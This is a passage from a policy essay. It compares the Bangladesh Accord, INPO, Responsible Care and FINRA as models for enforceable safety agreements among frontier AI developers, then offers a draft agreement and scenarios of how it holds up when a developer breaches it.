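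Three weeks later, the first brands signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) with two international trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. A steering committee ran the programme, with three seats for brands, three for unions and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. The committee appointed a chief inspector, who could not work for any brand, union or factory at the same time. The committee could not interfere with inspections unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The inspector had to publish each report within six weeks.

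Each brand promised to make its supplier factories, which did not sign the agreement, carry out repairs by a deadline, and to warn and eventually drop any that refused. It also promised to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. The brands paid for the programme in proportion to how much clothing they bought, up to $500,000 a year each.

Early inspections found hazards in every factory. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) counted 131,953 of them in 1,621 factories and reported that inspectors had confirmed that 97,235, about three-quarters, had been repaired. The programme cost $11 million a year, just over $4 per worker covered. At the start, 97% of the factories had gates that could trap people in a fire, and by March 2018 nearly all of them had fixed the problem. Expensive repairs took much longer. That month, 1,247 factories were behind schedule, and 823 still lacked a proper fire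 alarm.

The brands carried out their threat. Anner counted 96 factories that lost all their Accord customers for failing to make repairs. PBS's *5 years after the world’s largest garment factory collapse* puts the number at 109 and adds that a factory could qualify again after 18 months if it had made the repairs. The diamond dealers also preferred suspensions that could be lifted.

Deaths in the garment sector fell from about 71 a year to 17 in the five years after the Accord began, according to research cited in NYU Stern's *Research on worker safety at factories in Bangladesh* (2019). But a single collapse can kill more people than die in twenty ordinary years, so a few years with fewer deaths are weak evidence about the risk of another Rana Plaza. Inspectors found 50 buildings so weak that people had to leave them temporarily, which is better evidence about that risk.

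Bossavie, Cho and Heath, writing for VoxEU, used labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with workers in similar industries. Working conditions in the garment industry improved by 0.45 standard deviations after the Rana Plaza collapse. But by 2016 women's wages were 25% lower than the comparison predicted, and women were 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract. The estimates cover every reform after the collapse, including a higher minimum wage, so they do not isolate the Accord's effect. They suggest, however, that factories recovered some of the cost of safety from their workers. The brands had promised to make repairs affordable, yet Anner found that the price of trousers exported to the United States fell by 13% after the collapse. Factory managers interviewed for an LSE blog article said they had received no loans or other help with repairs.

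### Whether the binding part mattered

Anner attributes the Accord's success partly to its legal force. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety is a natural comparison. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies formed it after refusing to join the Accord because they feared open-ended liability. It had 29 members, no union representatives on its board and no comparable liability clause. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it nonetheless worked in much the same way, by inspecting factories, overseeing repairs and cutting off suppliers that would not cooperate.

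This weakens the argument that a safety agreement has to be enforceable in court. But the two programmes were not independent. Babylon Garments, for example, supplied both H&M, an Accord member, and Walmart, so the same repairs could satisfy both programmes. The Alliance also had to avoid looking worse than a stricter rival that published its results. It began closing down in 2018, while the Accord's members negotiated a new contract. A voluntary programme can evidently do well for five years while the public is still angry, but AI developers would need an agreement that lasted after public attention had moved on.

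Neither programme reached the factories that did subcontracted work for larger suppliers. Barrett and colleagues visited one that had 150 employees and was sewing sportswear for Italian brands. The owner had obtained detailed blueprints for a fire-prevention system in order to register with a trade association, but had installed none of it. An AI developer could likewise publish an impressive safety framework and follow little of it, and only an inspection would reveal this.

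### Two cases in The Hague

In 2016 the unions accused two brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and of failing to make the repairs affordable. The accusations went first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) reports that two committee members, one from each side, investigated each case, but the committee could not reach a majority in either. In the second case it split three to three, with the union representatives finding that the charge had merit and the brand representatives finding that it did not.

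A committee made up only of brands would presumably have cleared the company. AI developers that judged one another without outsiders would be in the same position, since each would know that its own case might be next.

The unions took both brands to arbitration. They asked the arbitrators to declare that the brands had broken the Accord, make them put the cost of repairs in escrow, and order extra pay for workers who had faced the danger. The brands denied breaking the Accord and argued that the unions had no committee decision to appeal because the committee had deadlocked.

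The tribunal rejected that argument in September 2017. The Accord did not say what form a decision had to take, and a committee with 21 days could hardly be expected to produce a detailed judgment. The committee had investigated, discussed the evidence and recorded its conclusion in writing, which was enough to count as a decision. If it had not been, three votes could have blocked every claim.

The two brands that the unions had accused wanted the tribunal to keep the cases confidential. The tribunal refused a blanket confidentiality order because the Accord affected more than 1,600 factories and 2 million workers. But the Accord protected information linking particular brands to particular factories, and the parties had chosen rules that made hearings private. The tribunal therefore released basic facts and edited versions of documents but kept the brands' names secret, as the Permanent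 Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2017) explains.

The arbitrators never decided whether either brand had broken the Accord. The first brand settled in December 2017, 17 months after the unions' claim, and the second in January 2018, two months before its hearing. The tribunal closed the cases in July, once both brands had done what they promised, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018).

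The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a union fund for workers. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) presents this as proof that binding agreements work. But the repair money comes to about $13,000 per factory, and the Accord put the average repair cost at about $250,000 per factory. The claim may have achieved more than the money. When the unions filed it, none of the brand's known factories had finished its repairs. A year later, one factory had gone from about 50% to more than 90% complete, although many others were still near 50%.

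The arbitration clause had flaws that anyone drafting a similar contract for AI developers would want to avoid. It named no seat or institution, and it cited UNCITRAL's Model Law, a template for national statutes, instead of a set of arbitration rules. An arbitration specialist criticised the drafting in Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*. The brands later said the flaws might make the clause unworkable, but agreed to arbitrate these two disputes under UNCITRAL's arbitration rules. A less cooperative company could have spent a year or more fighting over the clause in court.

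Cost was another obstacle. The unions had to deposit €150,000 towards the tribunal's expenses, and an American law firm represented them for free. A public-interest claimant against an AI developer would need its own legal budget, because it could not count on free lawyers for every case.

### The Accord after 2018

Foreign brands and unions stepped in because Bangladesh's state inspectors were too few and too poorly trained to police the industry. The state later nearly stopped them. A court order threatened to close the Accord's operations in Bangladesh at the end of November 2018, and the High Court repeatedly postponed its hearing on the matter, according to the chronology in *Rana Plaza six years on* (2019). The government and the factory owners' association opposed the foreign-run programme. In June 2020 a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the Accord's staff and inspections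 (International Accord's *RSC*). Factory owners sit on its board alongside brands and unions. A contract between foreign companies could not keep inspectors in the country against the government's wishes, and a government could also bar inspectors from an AI developer's data centres.

Brands and unions signed new versions of their contract in 2018, 2021 and 2023. The latest runs for three years and then renews automatically for another three. In September, International Accord (2026) announced that 300 brands had signed, more than ever before. They buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan. Signing is still voluntary, and IndustriALL reported that four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss, did not intend to renew the agreement for that country.

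In Bangladesh, the programme covered 248 brands, 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers at the end of September (International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*). Inspectors had confirmed the repair of 81% of 156,325 hazards by the end of June, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Repair rates vary widely by type of hazard. The Council's report for March gives 92% for electrical hazards but only 54% for fire alarms and 52% for sprinklers and other fire-suppression systems. The figures will never reach 100%, because new factories keep joining and inspectors keep finding new problems. But thirteen years after Rana Plaza, many factories still lack the equipment that would matter most in a fire. If an AI agreement reported only the share of its rules that developers followed, that figure could similarly hide the fact that they were following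 the cheap rules and postponing the expensive ones.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling but realised what was wrong in time. Nobody passed a clear warning to other plants of the same type. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

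American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, partly so that each plant would learn about near misses at the others. The utilities wrote its standards and fund it, and their chief executives make up its board. It has about 300 staff and another 60 on loan from the industry (Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Teams that include engineers from other utilities visit each plant, watch people work and report shortcomings. Ho Nieh, who chairs the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

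The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine anyone. It gives each plant a grade and reveals the grades to the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the executives' belief that another serious accident anywhere would ruin all of them, so each had reason to care how the others ran their plants.

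Opinions differ on how much peer pressure can do alone. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the executives and to its harsh but private reviews, not to federal authority or penalties. Rees thought the regulator mattered a great deal, and compared it to a gorilla in the closet. His best evidence is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the company's board condemning its management, and its two most senior executives soon left. The letter was influential, but the plant was already closed and losing money every day when he sent it.

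Reactor operators also have a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, they must all contribute to the compensation if damages from an accident at any American plant exceed that plant's own insurance. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power and strongly prefers INPO to the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho says more cautiously that insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

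The industry's record has improved greatly. American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and by 2010 they had run more than 90% of the time for three years. A 1998 MIT study, which Camacho mentions, modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. INPO estimates that even a simple unexpected shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so the utilities gained financially as well as in safety. But every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's own lobby, the Nuclear Energy Institute, shares the credit among INPO, the utilities and a strong, independent regulator.

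INPO has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor lid. Neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed it on their visits. Because INPO keeps its reports confidential, the public could not check how it had judged the plant beforehand. A campaign group had tried to obtain some of INPO's reports from the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold them. Secrecy encourages operators to admit mistakes to one another, but outsiders have to take the system largely on trust.

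### Newcomers who do not want to join

The utilities that founded INPO mostly had regional monopolies. A customer in Ohio could not switch to a Pennsylvania company that ran its reactors better, so the utilities lost nothing by sharing what they had learned. Companies now developing new kinds of reactors do compete for customers and investors, and some will talk to INPO only after it signs a confidentiality agreement.

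Several companies developing new reactors are reluctant to take part. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, and an adviser to a third said it was too early to commit. These companies have no plants yet, so they can't offset the cost of joining with savings from running plants better. INPO is trying to recruit them because an accident at one of their plants would damage the established utilities.

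AI developers are much more like the newcomers than the old utilities. They sell to the same customers, guard their methods, and could gain from a rival's embarrassment, so they would probably find it harder than the utilities did to tell competitors what had gone wrong.

### Chemical companies that inspected themselves

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies elsewhere feared strict new laws. The Canadian industry association responded with the Responsible Care programme, and its American counterpart adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and preparing for emergencies. They reported their own progress, which no outsider checked, and the American association did not expel companies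 that fell behind.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the chemical releases that factories must report, to follow about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. By this measure, members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members.

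Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so the programme may not have caused the difference. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared it with other industries' programmes and found that it tended to attract the more polluting companies. Such companies gain the most from a respectable label, especially if nobody checks whether they deserve it. They also found that a forestry programme that did expel members attracted cleaner companies.

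Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger allowed for companies' reasons for joining. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership in the same programme cut accidents by more than two-thirds.

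A plausible explanation is that an explosion is expensive for the company, makes the news and reminds people of Bhopal, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours, a little at a time, and is hard to trace to a particular plant. If that is right, self-inspection may be enough for dangers that a company already wants to avoid. AI developers could then be fairly good at preventing theft of their weights but bad at preventing harm that nobody could trace to them, such as a model's help in planning an attack.

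In the 2000s, the American association replaced the programme's old codes with a management system that outside auditors had to certify, and it began publishing figures on members' performance. These changes address the obvious weakness that a company could simply declare that it complied. However, companies hire their own auditors, who mainly check whether a company has procedures and follows them, not whether it pollutes less than its competitors. The studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger end in 2001, before certification began, so they cannot show how much certification helped.

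All this research depended on a federal law that required members and non-members to report the same figures. Without it, the main evidence would have been the association's own progress reports, and Responsible Care would have looked like a success. Nothing comparable exists for frontier AI. Even California's transparency law does not require developers to publish incident figures that an economist could use to compare signatories with other developers.

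### Four conditions, and how AI developers compare

| Condition | Bangladesh Accord | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | Frontier developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inspection | Yes, with published reports | Partly: INPO staff and engineers from other utilities, with secret reports | No | Auditors whom each company hires |
| A party with a reason to sue | The unions | None, though fellow executives apply pressure | None | None under the public agreements |
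| Shared exposure to one firm's accident | Some, through bad publicity | Strong, including a common duty to compensate | Strong for disasters, weak for routine pollution | Uncertain |
| A credible regulator | Weak in Bangladesh | Yes | Yes, but it did not enforce the programme's codes | Some state laws; occasional federal intervention |

Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions is essential. INPO had no claimant, and the Accord had little help from the local regulator, so one condition can apparently make up for another. Responsible Care had neither inspectors nor a claimant, and it failed on pollution, where its members had least to fear from one another's conduct.

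Independent inspection would be harder to arrange for AI developers than for any of these industries, because the industries understood their main hazards far better. An inspector in Dhaka could see a locked gate, and an engineer could calculate how much weight a pillar would bear, but nobody has an equally reliable way to show that a model will not help someone build a weapon. For what can be checked, INPO's example suggests that inspectors should watch people at work as well as read records, since records alone would hardly have shown that operators at Peach Bottom were asleep.

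The unions are even harder to replace. They existed before the Accord, had millions of members and their own income, and wanted safer factories for reasons unrelated to selling clothes. People whom an AI accident might harm have no such organisation. Developers could give the unions' role to a public-interest claimant, but they would have little reason to do so unless they faced the kind of public anger that followed Rana Plaza.

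It is unclear whether AI developers share one another's risks. A disaster could bring harsh laws for all of them, as the utilities feared after Three Mile Island, but a smaller accident might benefit competitors, since customers could switch to them the same day. Developers could create a stronger common interest by copying the Price-Anderson Act in a contract. Suppose, for illustration, that six developers agree to pay $5 billion each towards compensation if any one of them causes a major accident. If each has a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, a careful member can expect to pay an average of about $250 million a year for accidents caused by the other five. It would therefore gain by spending $50 million a year on joint inspections that halved the risk. However, the arrangement might tempt a developer to hide a dangerous incident from partners who would be angry about the cost.

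The nuclear case also shows how a private body can weaken the regulator it depends on. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect power plants less often, and that Nieh has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If Rees was right, that culture owed a good deal to fear of the NRC. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the 2010 spill, wanted an organisation like INPO for oil companies, but as a supplement to government regulation. Morse calls this point key in *BP Deepwater Horizon*. In *Safety is not proprietary*, the commission asked for more effective government oversight as well as a change in the industry's culture. The planned Standards Authority for AI would start without federal oversight, so a developer that ignored its criticism, as Peach Bottom's owner ignored INPO's, might have no regulator to fear.

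## Private rules with a state behind them, and a draft agreement between developers

Federal law requires American stockbrokers to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokers fund and a federal agency supervises. Hassabis took FINRA as the model for an AI standards body in July, and the Trump administration was considering a similar plan that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

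### How FINRA works

Nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public must belong to FINRA. FINRA drafts its own rules but must file them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members.

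If a FINRA examiner finds that a brokerage firm has been using customers' money for its own trades, FINRA's enforcement staff file a complaint. A panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry hears the case and can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm may appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's main power is exclusion. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue an expelled broker for an unpaid fine of about $1 million. Brokers pay their fines because they want to stay in business. But in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

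FINRA also runs an arbitration service. A broker must arbitrate if a customer asks, even if their contract has no arbitration clause, and FINRA can suspend a broker that does not pay an award. The customer never joined FINRA, but has a claim under its rules and a strong means of collecting, both of which the hospital in the earlier example lacked.

In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the statute that gave brokers' code of conduct legal force. Brokers continued with a voluntary organisation, but it had no power over firms that did not join. The Maloney Act of 1938 then let members of a registered association deny non-members the discounts they gave one another, which made staying out expensive. Congress did not make membership compulsory for nearly all brokers until 1983. AI developers could ask for a law like the 1938 act that permits limited penalties that might otherwise be an illegal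 boycott.

The planned Standards Authority would start in roughly the same position as the brokers in 1935. A developer that disliked a rule could resign. No public agency would have approved the rules, and a customer could challenge them under competition law.

A private body with state backing can still regulate badly. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member of FINRA, and he had held senior posts in its predecessor, yet FINRA's examiners missed his enormous fraud. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, concludes from the history of finance that bodies like FINRA are useful in limited ways but are no substitute for public oversight.

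The Long-Term Stock Exchange has asked the SEC to approve standards that would require a yearly independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). But companies can choose to list their shares on another exchange, as Anthropic did with Nasdaq.

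### Proposals for AI

Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets, in which a government sets a result it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve this result, and keeps auditing them. Every company in the field must hire a licensed regulator but may choose which one. The regulators compete to invent better methods, such as software that samples a bank's transactions automatically. They could also hold licences in several countries, which would suit developers that work across borders.

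This should work best for accidents that are common enough to count. A government could soon tell whether cars under one regulator crashed more often than cars under another, but it could not count the epidemics each regulator had prevented. It would have to judge their procedures instead, and that takes technical knowledge governments lack. There are also few frontier developers, so a regulator that lost one client might lose much of its income. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model will not suit every case. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' clients.

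Ball's scheme rewards developers for joining. In the version published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, a state's attorney general or a commission licenses private certifiers, which audit developers once a year. A certified developer is protected in that state from all tort claims, meaning lawsuits over injury or damage, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball's fuller proposal limits this protection to harm from customers' misuse.

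Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the state can revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer covered by that certifier then loses its protection. In Ball's example, a certifier lets one developer skip an expensive security fix, and attackers steal the data of hundreds of millions of users. The certifier's other client did nothing wrong and can find a new certifier, but the careless developer may struggle to find one. A state might hesitate to use this power against a certifier that covered most of the industry, much as governments hesitate to close a large bank.

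Ball argues that lawsuits can make companies less open. A developer that discovers an unlikely but terrible danger may keep quiet so it can later say nobody could have foreseen the harm. The problem is real, but Ball's solution would take claims away from people like the hospital's patients in return for a certificate of uncertain value. One reader of the newsletter replied that companies need a reason to care about outcomes as well as procedures. Another doubted that any existing safety assessment was good enough for certification. Developers may also leave whenever they like and lose only the protection, so the scheme has little influence over a company that is not worried about lawsuits.

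The Council on Foreign Relations article starts from the idea of a FINRA-style body and discusses how to design it. Under Google's proposal, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The article warns that developers who pay their own evaluators would resemble the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends separating three functions: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, providing shared testing equipment, and evaluation. Only money from outside the industry should pay for the definitions, while developers could pay for the equipment.

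The article also notes that a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, and that allies might not trust an industry-funded American body. Its advice on funding is good, but a legislature that pays for the standards can also cut the budget. The article says that people able to test frontier models increasingly work for the companies, so a body independent of the industry may have trouble hiring them.

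A body independent of the industry could still depend on the president. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, including the SEC, which supervises FINRA. Gadinis prefers how accountants make international rules. Their standards board began in 1973 as a professional club and became independent in 2001, after the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it did. Securities regulators can veto who sits on the board but not the standards it writes, which more than 140 jurisdictions require. AI developers could start a similar board without Congress, but its standards would bind every developer only if governments required them.

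Amodei's November proposals give government the largest role. They list five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes what these would mean in practice. A developer would have to assess a frontier model when it started training the model or using it internally. Public agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in banks. Developers could not go ahead with a model whose capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Unlike Ball, Amodei would leave developers open to lawsuits, and states could go further than federal law.

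The speed limit would make developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to competitive pressure. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which shows that a developer will accept some delay on its own. But Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

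OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026), but OpenAI's essay does not name an enforcer. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and David Sacks called them regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). The capture charge has some force, since Anthropic can afford to comply with rules that a smaller rival could not, but the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

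Gadinis's argument raises the harder problem that an agency with the power to stop a training run, based on tests that nobody fully trusts, could favour the president's friends. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. That would help, especially if developers could appeal to a court.

None of this is federal law yet. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but the president would still have to sign a bill. Trump's June executive order sets up only a voluntary review of up to 30 days and rules out mandatory licences, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*.

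### How state laws could support a private promise

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois hold developers to their own safety commitments, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If Company A copied a rule from a private agreement into the safety framework it publishes under California's act, breaking the rule would also break state law. The attorney general could then sue A without waiting for an arbitration award.

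The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for A. New York's law allows up to $3 million for a repeated violation. A could also amend its framework to drop the rule. Rivals and victims cannot sue under the California act, so enforcement depends on an attorney general who may not know what happened inside the company. A private agreement could help by letting its auditors send their findings to the state.

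The state laws could change. Trump has signed an order meant to curtail state rules on AI, though the states have continued to legislate. A federal law that replaced the state laws, rather than setting a minimum that states could exceed, would remove this support.

### A draft agreement

The following draft uses the parts of earlier systems that seem most likely to work for AI. It leaves out duties an auditor could not check, and its figures are illustrative.

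1. Duties. Until a new frontier model has completed the listed tests, a member may use it internally only for testing and safety work. Two employees must approve any copying of model weights. A member must report listed incidents within 72 hours and deposit a digital fingerprint of its computing logs every evening.
2. Tests. A technical committee chooses the tests and may replace them on 30 days' notice. Most of its members must work for no developer. Every company may test more than the agreement requires.
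3. Auditors. The arbitration body assigns each member an auditor for two years and pays the auditor from a common fund. Auditors may return as often as they need to and speak to any employee.
4. Escrow. Each member deposits money with a bank in proportion to its spending on computing power. The bank pays out when it receives an award.
5. Charges. A member owes $10 million for each day of early internal use, even if no harm follows. The members want this rule in order to protect outsiders as well as themselves.
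6. Emergency orders. An emergency arbitrator may order a member to preserve records or stop using a model, and must consider harm to outsiders.
7. Public-interest claimant. A named non-profit organisation, with funding fixed five years ahead, receives every audit report and may bring a claim without having suffered a loss. It must publish the terms of any settlement.
8. Publication. The arbitration body publishes each ruling within 14 days, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. It sends urgent safety warnings to members and public safety institutes at once.
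9. Suspension. A member that disobeys a ruling loses its vote on new rules until it complies, but still receives safety warnings.
10. Public law. Members copy these duties into their published safety frameworks. The agreement limits nobody's legal rights.
11. Clearance. The agreement takes effect after the competition authorities have reviewed it. A separate agreement to delay every release by sixty days takes effect only if a statute allows it.
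12. Disputes and exit. Arbitrators sit in London under the ICC's rules and apply English law. A member may leave on a year's notice, and claims against it survive.

English law suits the agreement because of its rules on agreed sums and emergency arbitrators. Members would need clearance even without the release delay, because the rule on internal use may slow their research a little.

### An early use that the auditor finds

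Company A has trained a new model and begun thirty days of required tests. It has $500 million in escrow. On Day 0 its auditor finds that the model has already been writing code for the company's next model.

| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Auditor | Finds 40 research jobs that began nine days earlier; informs A, the arbitration body and the public-interest claimant |
| 1 | A and the claimant | A says the jobs were tests of the model's coding ability; the claimant asks for an emergency arbitrator |
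| 2 | Emergency arbitrator | Orders A to preserve its logs, before hearing A's side |
| 4 | Emergency arbitrator | Hears A by video and orders it to stop all use except testing and safety work; A obeys that evening |
| 10 | Neutral expert | Examines the jobs on A's premises and finds that 33 of the 40 were ordinary research |
| 15 | Emergency arbitrator | Confirms the order and tells A to keep the new code out of its next model until the tests end |
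| 21 | A | Completes the tests; the model passes, so the emergency arbitrator lifts the order |
| 100 | Three arbitrators | Find that A broke the rule for 14 days; order it to pay $140 million and $3 million in costs |
| 103 | Bank | Pays $143 million from A's deposit, which A must refill within 30 days |
| 114 | Arbitration body | Publishes the ruling |

A argues that no harm followed because the model passed. The arbitrators reject this because the rule required A to test first, and A could not have known that the model would pass. The $140 million goes into the common fund. B did not have to bring the case and receives none of the money, so it has no financial reason to invent accusations.

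The charge deters breaches only if auditors catch enough of them. If each day of early use is worth $4 million to A, a charge of $10 million a day deters A only if auditors catch more than two in five breaches.

No judge takes part in this version. A obeys because it wants to remain in the agreement, and the bank already has the money. The California attorney general can read the published ruling and may seek a further penalty for A's breach of its own framework.

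### A signatory that expects to win for good

Suppose A believes it is six months from a lead nobody could overcome, worth $200 billion. Using the untested model for 180 days would cost it $1.8 billion in charges. If doing so raised A's chance of gaining the lead by one percentage point, the expected gain would be $2 billion, so A would expect to profit even if it were certain to be caught and to pay in full.

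The auditor makes the same discovery on Day 0. On Day 1 A cancels the auditor's passes, saying that the project has become too sensitive. The emergency arbitrator orders A to stop on Day 4, but A carries on. The agreement fails at this point because nobody acting under it can enter A's data centre or turn off its computers. Suspending A's vote on future tests does little to deter it, because A expects to have no competitors.

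The claimant asks an American court to enforce the order. A replies that the agreement is an illegal cartel and that stopping would help China. The judge may need weeks to decide, and A can appeal. If the judge orders A to stop, daily fines for contempt may not deter it either, but the threat of jail might persuade its executives to comply. The court could still stop A before the six months are over, especially if the government supports the claimant, but the government may support A instead if the army wants the new model.

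On Day 100 the arbitrators find that A has used the model for 110 days and owes $1.1 billion. The bank pays out the $500 million held in escrow. The claimant must go to court to collect the remaining $600 million, which A could easily afford.

By then the other members may have stopped complying. They learn from the dispute that A thinks it is close to winning, and Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing more about a rival's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. B could ask the arbitrators to release it from the testing rule, or ignore the rule as A did. Keeping the case secret would delay this reaction, but it would also hide the danger from governments and the public.

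A may be wrong about its lead. Parekh reports Amodei's observation that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a rival might catch up. But the agreement fails if A believes it can win, even if A is mistaken. If A were more careful, it could also keep the auditor from finding anything by running the work on its own computers, leaving it out of the logs, and depositing a valid fingerprint of the false records.

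Amodei's legislation would give the public a better chance on Day 1, because evaluators would have a legal right to stay in the building and an agency could order the work to stop without proving a breach of contract. But the agency would have to be willing to act against a company the president might favour, and it would have no power over a developer in China.

### Which clauses need a state

All contracts rely on courts to some extent, including the bank's promise to pay out the escrow. The table shows where a public authority would have to act.

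| Clause | Without a state | What only a state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, weight security and tests | Works among members that want the rules | Bind companies that never signed |
| Assigned auditors | Works while the member lets them in | Enter against the member's will |
| Escrow and daily charges | Works up to the amount on deposit | Collect the rest |
| Emergency orders | Works if the member obeys | Stop a member that refuses |
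| Public-interest claimant, published rulings and suspension | Works, though a defiant member may not care | Punish conduct that a ruling exposes |
| Duties copied into safety frameworks | Only informs the public | Penalise a breach of the framework |
| Competition clearance and the release delay | Does not work | Review the agreement and protect the delay by statute |

Members could rely less on courts by making larger deposits. If A had placed $2 billion in escrow, the bank could have paid the whole charge for six months of early use from escrow. But A would still have thought the early use was worth the charge.
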